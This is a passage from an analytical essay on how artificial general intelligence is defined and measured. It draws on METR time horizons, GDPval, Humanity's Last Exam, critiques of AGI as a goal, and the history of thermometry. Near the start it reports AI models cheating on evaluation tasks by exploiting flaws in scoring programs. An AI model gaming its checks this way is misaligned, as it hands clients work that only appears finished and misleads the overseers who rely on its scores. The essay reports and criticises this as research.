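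In June 2026 METR found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Sol could manage about a day and a half of a person's work at the lower figure and nearly seven weeks at the higher one.

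The range is so wide partly because the longest horizons are longer than most of the tasks. If k is 0.5, a model that completes 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completes 80 per cent has a horizon of 256 hours. Scoring a modest number of attempts differently can therefore change the horizon more than twentyfold. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and did not regard its June figures as robust.

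If AGI is defined by useful work, cheating should count as failure, because a program that passes its checks but doesn't work is useless to the client. This is a reason to use the lower figure. It is also a reason to use human judges, who can notice such cheating, although they need an hour or more to mark work that a scoring program can mark in seconds.

| Measure | Source of tasks | Judges | Result |
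|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' work in 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | 47.6% at least as good as the professional's (Claude Opus 4.1, October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | Trained evaluators and subject experts | 2.5% acceptable to a client (best system, October 2025) |
| METR time horizon | Mainly software tasks | Mostly scoring programs | 11.3 to over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) |

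The GDPval and Remote Labor Index results are a year old and predate every model that people called AGI in September 2026. They are better evidence of how much two tests of work can differ than of what AI can do now.

Even perfect results wouldn't settle whether "most" work means most projects or most of the money paid for them. Half of the Remote Labor Index projects cost $200 or less, but the average is $633 because a few are very expensive. A system that completed only the cheaper half would earn no more than about a sixth of the money.

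### Replacing jobs without a general system

A more basic objection is that machines could take over most paid work without any of them being general. One system might translate contracts, another drive lorries and a third read X-rays, each useless at the others' jobs. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so it seems to let a collection of narrow systems count as AGI if together they outperform people at most economically valuable work. The 2019 contract rules this out by using the singular.

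In 1800 most Americans worked in farming. Tractors and combine harvesters now do much of that work far better than people can, but nobody thinks a tractor has general intelligence. The work that counts as economically valuable also changes over time. As machines made food cheaper, people went into other work, and farming became a small part of the economy. If this continues, the best-paid work will increasingly be whatever machines can't yet do, and a system could keep improving without ever outperforming people at most of it. To avoid this, a definition has to specify which year's jobs it covers. GDPval in effect does so by using wages from May 2024 to choose its occupations.

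Profit is a worse guide than work, because it depends on prices and competition as well as on ability. Alphabet, the owner of Google, made about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising, though its search engine is not AGI. Conversely, five companies might release equally brilliant systems and compete until none of them made a profit, and the benefit would go to their customers. Adoption also matters, since a hospital may have to keep a doctor's signature on every diagnosis long after the software has become more accurate than the doctor. And a definition based on pay excludes looking after one's own children, though it includes the same work when a nanny does it.

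Defenders of the economic view can reply that the definition was meant to measure usefulness. OpenAI's definition appears in a promise that AGI would benefit everyone, and the effects that people hope for or fear come from what machines do in the economy. A translator who loses her job to a program is no better off if that program can't drive. A government that expects mass unemployment needs to know how much work machines can do and how soon, but it has little reason to care whether one system does that work or many do.

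This is a good reason to measure automation, but it makes the word "general" unnecessary. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, the economic evidence bears on general intelligence only when the same system does many different jobs. Nilsson saw this difficulty in 2005 and called for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. His idea suggests a test not yet tried in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or METR's work. An employer could give one system a job it had never done, with the few weeks of training and occasional correction that a new employee gets, and then repeat this with a different job.

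## The case against using AGI as a target

Nilsson's employment test, like the other proposals so far, assumes that people could recognise AGI if they agreed on a definition and a way to measure it. Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask "Is it AGI yet?" Some argue that humans have no general intelligence for a machine to match. Others argue that the term contains value judgments that no measurement can settle, or that nothing of practical importance happens when a system first qualifies as AGI. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

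### Whether human intelligence is general

People call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things and because humanity can train someone for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, consider both reasons circular, because anyone who defines generality by what humans can do will find that humans are general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote the paper, has long made this argument.

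The main example Goldfeder and colleagues give is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen is excellent compared with other people, but a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and failed to notice because they had only one another for comparison. In their view, evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world, which is why walking is easier than chess for people but harder than chess for computers.

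Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

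A simple count supports them. A table that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁰ entries, or about a billion billion. A memory of a million billion bits could hold less than a thousandth of it, and almost no such table can be compressed enough to fit. But the same limit applies to a computer with that much memory. The count shows that no physical system is universal, which Hassabis could accept. It doesn't show that "general" is the wrong word for people, because the word can mean broad, as it does in "general practitioner".

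Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call two other definitions, one by Chollet and one by Hendrycks and colleagues, inconsistent because both describe a limited, human range of abilities as general. They also think nobody could fully test for OpenAI's version of AGI, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

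The charge of inconsistency would disappear if the definitions used another word, such as "broad". Goldfeder and colleagues foresee this reply and say that the wrong word leads researchers to make machines imitate people when the machines could do useful things that people can't. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but researchers can still ask whether a machine has the breadth of a human adult.

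Their own goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to Chollet's view, but they drop the word "general" and his comparison with people.

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal has some of the faults they find in AGI definitions. "Any task humans can do" covers as many tasks as any of those definitions, and checking whether a system exceeds humans requires a human baseline. The paper's abstract limits the tasks to important ones, but the formal definition doesn't. The paper also leaves "useful" undefined. Measuring speed requires choosing a unit, since Astra used fewer actions than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost far more.

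Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are finite, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem includes problems with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. They also count a large model as specialising when it sends each query to a different part of itself. By that definition, a single system that did everything could still be specialised, and their advice would no longer conflict with building AGI.

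LeCun also doubts that today's language models can get there. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each word, the chance that it writes *n* words without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per thousand words, a thousand-word answer is free of errors about 37 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, so it applies poorly to a system that tests its own program and fixes it when it fails. LeCun and his co-authors prefer systems with a world model, an internal simulation that lets them predict the results of their actions.

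### Generality without intelligence

LeCun would give up generality and keep the ability to learn. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up intelligence and keep generality. They find three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- Generality: a system should do well at many different tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can stand for everything that matters.
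- Realism: success comes from a real property called intelligence.

They argue that testers need only the first. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One designs for all three sports and succeeds. Another designs for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind the three sports and finds that no single version of it fits all three. But the example assumes this last result, and among people, fitness and coordination help in all three sports.

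For a finite list of tasks, their first definition of generality is a weighted average:

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is how often that task comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at writing and 0.2 at planning. If 80 per cent of the tasks are writing and the rest are planning, its generality is 0.76. If those shares are reversed, its generality is 0.34. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks but do not specify what it should represent.

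They also point out that an average can hide important differences. One model may fail only on the easiest tasks and another only on the hardest, and both can have the same average. They therefore plot ψ(h), the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and measure how widely its successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

The average difficulty of the tasks a model solves is h̄, and the model's generality is now 1/S, where S is the spread. A small spread is supposed to mean that the model succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then fails. Three imaginary models show which patterns of success and failure actually get a high generality score.

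| Model | Spread (S) | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 1 | 0.29 | 3.46 |
| Solves every task up to difficulty 4 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| Solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 4 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

The second model can do everything the other two can and more, but it gets the lowest score, so the formula can't measure generality by itself. The plain average ranks these models more sensibly.

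Dhar and colleagues have a better argument for dropping the word "intelligence". If a company knows which tasks a model does reliably, it learns little more from hearing that the model is intelligent. But the company still has to decide which tasks to count and how much weight to give each.

### Values that measurement cannot settle

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that such decisions can't be purely technical. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body and says it is in a good state. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having.

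Some of these decisions are easy to miss. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI, they implied that the models' weaknesses, such as arithmetic and factual accuracy, mattered less. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks, although, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, these seem no harder to score than mental ones.

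Many definitions also base intelligence on how well a system achieves its goals, regardless of whether those goals are good. By that standard, a machine that succeeded in turning the world into paperclips would be highly intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could instead include judging which goals are worth pursuing, so that a machine might refuse an order. Whether people want such machines is a political question, and engineers who agree about every test result may still disagree about the answer.

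Measurement is still possible. Once people have decided that AGI must include looking after children, whether a machine can do so is a question of fact, just as a nurse can find out who is above a blood pressure limit once doctors have agreed on one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value judgments as a flaw, but they object when experts and companies present theirs as neutral. They propose assessing intelligence in the social settings where people use it, and giving the people AI affects a say in which kinds are worth building.

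All three joined a larger group that wants the field to give up the goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Researchers use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because almost any result can look like progress towards it.
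- Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones.
- Money, luck or a fashionable benchmark determines what researchers aim for.
- Developers promise a system that can do anything, and put off deciding what it is for.
- A few rich companies set the goals, while other disciplines and the affected communities have little influence.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems, and credit Morris and colleagues with reducing the first. But they want to avoid having one goal for the whole field, and they think people like AGI mainly because it promises one. They also doubt that careful definitions can overcome the hype around the word.

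Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' examples show that AI research has these problems, but they don't compare work aimed at AGI with other AI research, so it is hard to tell how much the goal of AGI contributes to them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI and depends even more on values. They hope democratic debate could make it more definite, but such debate could also produce a definition of AGI.

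### Whether anything happens at the line

AGI is a vague target, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching it would not change the world. Their May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had exploded and which soon affected war and politics. AGI has no such visible threshold, and they expect its economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work.

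Some critics of using AGI as a target think it will be impossible to recognise when it arrives. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but those effects depend on more than the system itself. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. A definition based on effects can therefore only be applied in retrospect. Test scores could be used to identify AGI on the day of its release, but a system can meet a definition based on them without being useful.

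Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish between a system's capability (its capacity to solve tasks) and its power (its ability to change its surroundings). People decide how much power a system gets. A mediocre program that controls a bank's payments can do more damage than a brilliant one that only answers questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't think any level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

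For a time, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, but only because the two companies had agreed that it should, so their contract does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for them. They admit that AI might speed up AI research without limit and cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of this. But they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without meeting the definition. Their argument therefore counts against treating AGI as a threshold, but not against using other thresholds. Their forecast of slow adoption is also less certain than they suggest, because it compares AI to electricity, which could not write software or train its own users.

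Melanie Mitchell, who warned against reading machines' exam scores like people's, gives another reason to doubt that there is a single threshold to cross. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she observes that an AI system may solve one problem and fail at a very similar one. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, all the models they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190 whatever their size. Newer models may well get this problem right, but Mitchell is concerned that nobody can tell from a model's successes where it will fail next.

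The same unevenness makes it hard to predict when AI will take over a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. Mitchell notes that AI has replaced no radiologists and that there is now a serious shortage of them. A job requires someone to connect many tasks, of which classifying an image is only one, and to adapt when circumstances change.

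Because AI is progressing unevenly, it may also meet some definitions of AGI long before others. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, explains that it might have met them all at about the same time if it had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human.

### Whether a vague target can still be useful

Defenders of the term can reply that many useful concepts are vague. Chen and colleagues make this argument by comparing general intelligence with life and health. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear from far away, but people disagree about its border once they arrive. A driver leaving Chicago can set off without knowing whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area.

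Toner accepts that vague concepts such as life and justice are useful. She says "AGI" was helpful in the early 2000s because it distinguished a distant possibility from programs that could only filter spam or detect credit card fraud. But she thinks the best systems are now inside the "fuzzy cloud" of things people mean by the term, so using it causes more confusion than it prevents.

Irving's comparison is consistent with much of this criticism. It supports using AGI as a direction for people who are still far away, but the people arguing about Astra are near the border. A driver in Santa Cruz can't tell whether she has arrived by checking how far she has driven. The comparison also shows where the critics go too far. A driver in the middle of San Francisco has arrived wherever the border is drawn, and a system that met every serious definition of AGI would likewise be AGI.

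Biologists study viruses without first agreeing whether they are alive, and doctors usually treat a particular illness rather than a lack of health. Instead of AGI, Toner likewise recommends naming the particular change that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Some of her other suggestions, such as conscious AI, are no clearer than AGI because there is no agreed test for them.

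Some decisions depend on where the border is. Surgeons usually may not remove a donor's heart until the donor is dead, so many countries have laws that define death by the permanent loss of brain function. Surgeons can use those laws to determine when they may operate, even if biologists disagree about what life is. A contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a similar rule, written for the decision that depends on it.

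## Why definitions of AGI tend to follow the tests

The parties to a contract can settle what counts as AGI by writing a rule, but researchers who say that a system has general intelligence mean to report a fact about it, so they need a test that tracks that fact. To check the test, they would have to compare its results with a list of systems that really are AGI, which they can't draw up without knowing what AGI is. But for machines, the only evidence that all sides accept comes from tests, so researchers have to use tests to work out the definition they need for checking those tests.

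This is circular, because the measure fixes the definition and the definition then justifies the measure. Benchmarks can still be some evidence of general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that they are of no value for inferring it from correct answers, since someone who passes a test may know only the answer key. But the height of the mercury in a thermometer is also only an effect of temperature, and people reliably infer the temperature from it, though they first had to solve a similar problem of circularity.

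### How temperature became measurable

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this story in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Nobody can see temperature, so experimenters infer it from something visible, such as the height of a liquid in a glass tube. They need to know how much the liquid expands at each temperature. They could find out by heating it and noting its height at each temperature, but only with a thermometer they already trusted. If X is the temperature and Y is the height, they need the function f in

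X = f(Y)

and they can't test any proposed f without measuring X in some other way. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, after the Greek word for law. AI researchers have the same problem if X is general intelligence and Y is a benchmark score.

Suppose an instrument maker marks three thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal steps. NYU's lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* show how much the thermometers' readings differ.

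| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at both ends of the scale only because their maker calibrated them to. Most accounts of AGI likewise agree that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence and an educated adult has it, but they disagree about language models.

Even the boiling point of water took work to establish. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Boiling became a usable standard only after experimenters specified the pressure and the vessel and learned to measure the temperature of the steam instead of the liquid.

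De Luc also tried to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must mix to a temperature halfway between them, which was 40 on his scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had settled this, and settling it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

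In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when he changed something that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another kind read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, since two with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

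Regnault's demand relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If instruments of one kind give two values, they can't all be right. But instruments can agree and still be wrong, like a hundred clocks that all stopped at noon. Regnault showed, without knowing the true temperature, that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones. He could not have used this method to choose between two kinds of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with each other.

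Further progress came from using imperfect instruments to correct one another, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. Regnault used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometer. He could accept this because the tubes held little air and mercury was accurate enough at moderate temperatures. The resulting air thermometer was better than the mercury thermometers and revealed their flaws. Another physicist, Claude Pouillet, measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device, and all of them gave about −40°C. Any of them could have been wrong, but their errors would have had different causes and were unlikely to be the same size. Lord Kelvin eventually defined temperature through the theory of heat, without relying on any particular liquid or gas.

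AI researchers have no such theory of intelligence, but they can already apply Regnault's demand because it doesn't require a definition of AGI. They can write two sets of questions by the same method and check whether each model scores similarly on both. The school arithmetic problems that Apple's researchers altered fail this check, because adding an irrelevant remark about small kiwis shouldn't change a model's score. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are less clearly a failure, because changing the harness may alter what the system can do as well as how well the test measures it.

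The parallel with temperature is limited. Thermometers that disagree can't all be right, because there is only one temperature to measure. But if a model does well on one test of intelligence and badly on another, both results may be right, because the tests may measure different abilities. Researchers may also have no agreed meaning to aim at. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on Chang's account, argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that definitions of intelligence contain value judgments, AGI resembles quality of life in this respect, and better tests alone won't produce agreement on what it means.

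### Intelligence as what the tests test

Another way to deal with the circle is to let the test define the property. Psychologists considered this in the 1920s, after US Army tests of First World War recruits seemed to show that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule. He argued that people had learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or bricks.

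*Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (Boring, 1923) contains the best-known statement of the opposite approach: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist, called this a narrow definition that psychologists should start from and extend as they observed more. They had already observed that people's scores changed little when they repeated a test, and that people who did well on one test tended to do well on another. Boring concluded that the tests shared a common factor, which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He suggested that some competent army surgeons who scored poorly had taken longer to learn their profession.

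Boring regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical term than "intelligence", which ordinarily means much more than a test score, but he wrote that "the damage is done". The term "general intelligence" has the same problem in AI.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman, also at Harvard, made a similar claim about scientific concepts in general. He wrote that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", a view now called operationalism. To Bridgman, measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the Moon by timing light involved, strictly speaking, two concepts of length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this view with his experiments. He had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at them, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure.

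The standard objection is that every new test would then define a new property. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that science would end up with an endless number of concepts of length and temperature. In AI, the three versions of ARC-AGI would measure three different properties, and ARC Prize would have created a fourth when it revised the scoring of ARC-AGI-3, so nobody could call one version a better test of the same property. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, pointed out that asking whether a test is valid also becomes pointless, because a test that defines a property can't fail to measure it.

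Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far. Even in 1927 he was willing to use one name for two operations if they gave the same results wherever both were possible. This suggests that a test of AGI, when given to people, should at least agree with what researchers already know about them from their schooling, their work and everyday acquaintance. If a test ranks a successful engineer below someone who can't follow simple instructions, it probably doesn't measure general intelligence.

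A test that passes this check with people may still fail with machines, just as pressure gauges that worked in ordinary laboratories failed in Bridgman's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, Chang defends a moderate operationalism that concerns how scientists extend a concept to new domains and doesn't reduce the concept's meaning to a measurement. Researchers extend a concept in this way when they apply "intelligence" to computer programs as well as people.

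### Declaring a score to be AGI

A definition of AGI becomes circular when someone stipulates that a certain result counts as AGI. The clearest example is the profit threshold of about $100 billion in the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. A system that could earn that much by placing advertisements would meet the threshold and count as AGI, even if it could do nothing else.

This may be acceptable in a contract, if both companies know what they have agreed to. But someone who reads that OpenAI has achieved AGI may wrongly conclude that the system could run a school. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their AGI score isn't tied to particular tests, so a better test of memory can replace a bad one. But they still chose the ten abilities and the requirement of full marks, and test results can't show that those choices are correct.

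### Keeping the questions that machines fail

To avoid saturation, researchers who build benchmarks often keep the tasks that current systems fail. Humanity's Last Exam, which followed MMLU, is an example. Hendrycks and others released MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, in 2020 because earlier tests had become too easy, but by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90 per cent on it.

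For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked experts for harder questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a Hebrew psalm. Each question first went to several leading models and advanced only if they couldn't answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Experts then reviewed these in two rounds. The final public set has 2,500 questions, and models' first scores on it were very low.

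| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 |
| o1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 |

Phan and colleagues present these scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts, but they acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design. A teacher could make even a knowledgeable pupil score almost nothing by setting an exam with only questions that the pupil had already got wrong. The comparison with human experts is also unusual, because each expert wrote questions in their own field, and hardly any individual could answer both the hummingbird question and the Hebrew one.

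The selection also affects a second finding, that the models were often confident in their wrong answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 90 per cent of the questions where it reports 90 per cent confidence. If someone collects only the questions from that group that it got wrong, the model will have reported 90 per cent confidence on all of them and been wrong every time. Some of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues measured may therefore come from the choice of questions, to the extent that the tested models make the same mistakes as the models used to screen the questions.

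Selecting questions that models fail also favours questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80 per cent of the others. The filter removes 760 of the 950 good questions but keeps all 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. The share of bad questions rises from 5 to about 21 per cent before expert review. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 per cent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly confirmed this and began to revise the set.

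Researchers still use the method. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, began with 2,200 computer-generated questions. It selected for human review the 1,013 questions that at most two of four models had answered correctly. It warns that questions all the models miss may be ambiguous or invalid. The four models averaged 36 per cent on those 1,013 questions, but this figure depends on both the cutoff and the models' abilities.

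Keeping hard questions is a sensible way to compare models, but it becomes circular when people define AGI as passing the newest unsolved test. Each success then leads to another test, and AGI stays just out of reach. Phan and colleagues avoided this mistake, writing that high accuracy on their exam would not by itself suggest AGI and that the exam would be far from the last benchmark. In September 2026 the exam's organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions, and by November the best model answered about 80 per cent of them correctly.

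Chollet's criterion for AGI reduces the problem by requiring that tasks be easy for ordinary people as well as hard for machines. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead test systems in randomly generated worlds that vary as much as possible, except that each contains some regularities. But whoever writes the program that generates the worlds still decides which kinds are common and which are rare. The paper says researchers may have to adapt the benchmark, because testing for AGI means assessing "a moving target".

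### Checking tests against other tests

People also accept a test when its results agree with those of other tests. Fourati, for example, cited GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores in support of his own measure. That agreement supports his measure only if ARC-AGI-2 measures general intelligence, and a defender of ARC-AGI-2 could cite Fourati's results in the same way.

Chen and colleagues cite a series of increasingly demanding tests. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a similar objection to their argument, that the series is only as valid as the tests in it. Chen and colleagues could reply that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, which is true if the tests have different weaknesses.

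The history of temperature supports both sides. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded, and concluded that his temperatures were far too high. Chang, whom NYU quotes, says that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". But the critics were right about the temperatures. Objects cool and air expands for different reasons, so the critics' methods were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

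AI benchmarks often have much more in common. Many consist of short questions with known answers, and developers may train a model on material that resembles several of them at once. When benchmarks share a flaw, their agreement is weak evidence of a system's ability. An exam and a month of supervised office work would check each other better, because practising exam questions does little to prepare a system for a customer who keeps changing her mind.

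### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a good measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Exam results may show which schools teach well until the government pays schools for results and teachers begin to drill pupils for the exam. AI developers have similar incentives, because benchmarks turn performance into an explicit target, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

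Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give several examples. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Some observers suspect developers of choosing training examples that closely resemble SWE-Bench, a programming test. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, but neither it nor the benchmark's maker disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft do not show that OpenAI broke the promise, but they argue that such arrangements undermine trust in the scores.

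Circularity is a different problem from Goodhart's law, which applies to a measure that once tracked a separate target. If AGI is defined as the ability to earn $100 billion, there is no separate target. A company can't cheat by finding an easy way to earn the money, because any way of earning it counts. Goodhart's law also doesn't explain the low first scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which came from how the organisers chose the questions, before any developer could train for it. And two tests can agree with each other while both measure the wrong thing from the day they appear.

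The remedies also differ. Keeping questions private helps protect a good test from Goodhart's law, but it can't fix a test that never measured general intelligence.

### Chess, language and moving goalposts

Critics of AI often seem to stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency called the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* begins with a friend of its author who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Chess was a common proxy for thinking, but it suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade such abilities to mere mechanical skills so they can keep seeing humans as special.

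Hofstadter is probably right about some people, but the standards have also fallen. Most definitions dropped physical tasks, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how they later narrowed to most economically valuable tasks done at a computer.

People also had a good reason to change their minds about chess. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything else. People learned that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence, and they could accept this without changing what they meant by intelligence. Similarly, Regnault did not change the meaning of temperature when he stopped trusting mercury thermometers above 100°C.

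Language is a harder case, because conversation is only one of many things that language models do well. A critic can still reasonably argue that the models aren't generally intelligent because they lack something articulate people have, such as lasting memory of new events. It is much less convincing to say that conversation was never a sign of intelligence when the only new fact is that a machine can now do it.

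According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, when Microsoft's researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model could do. They disagreed about whether those abilities counted as general intelligence, and further tests of GPT-4 would not have resolved that.

Revising a definition or test is honest when there is a reason for it besides wanting to call a machine AGI or to avoid doing so. The usual good reason is that a system passes the test but fails at things the test was supposed to predict. Another is that a requirement would exclude most people, as Chen and colleagues argue about universal expertise. Anyone revising a standard should also admit which earlier claim was wrong and explain, before the next results arrive, what the new test would show. ARC Prize did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI, because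 it had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

Such warnings are easy to give, though. Someone who attaches one to every test can't be accused of changing his standard for AGI, because he never set one. Critics who want others to see their doubts as more than habit should describe at least one result that would change their minds, even if no single test could produce it.

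### When the circle does harm

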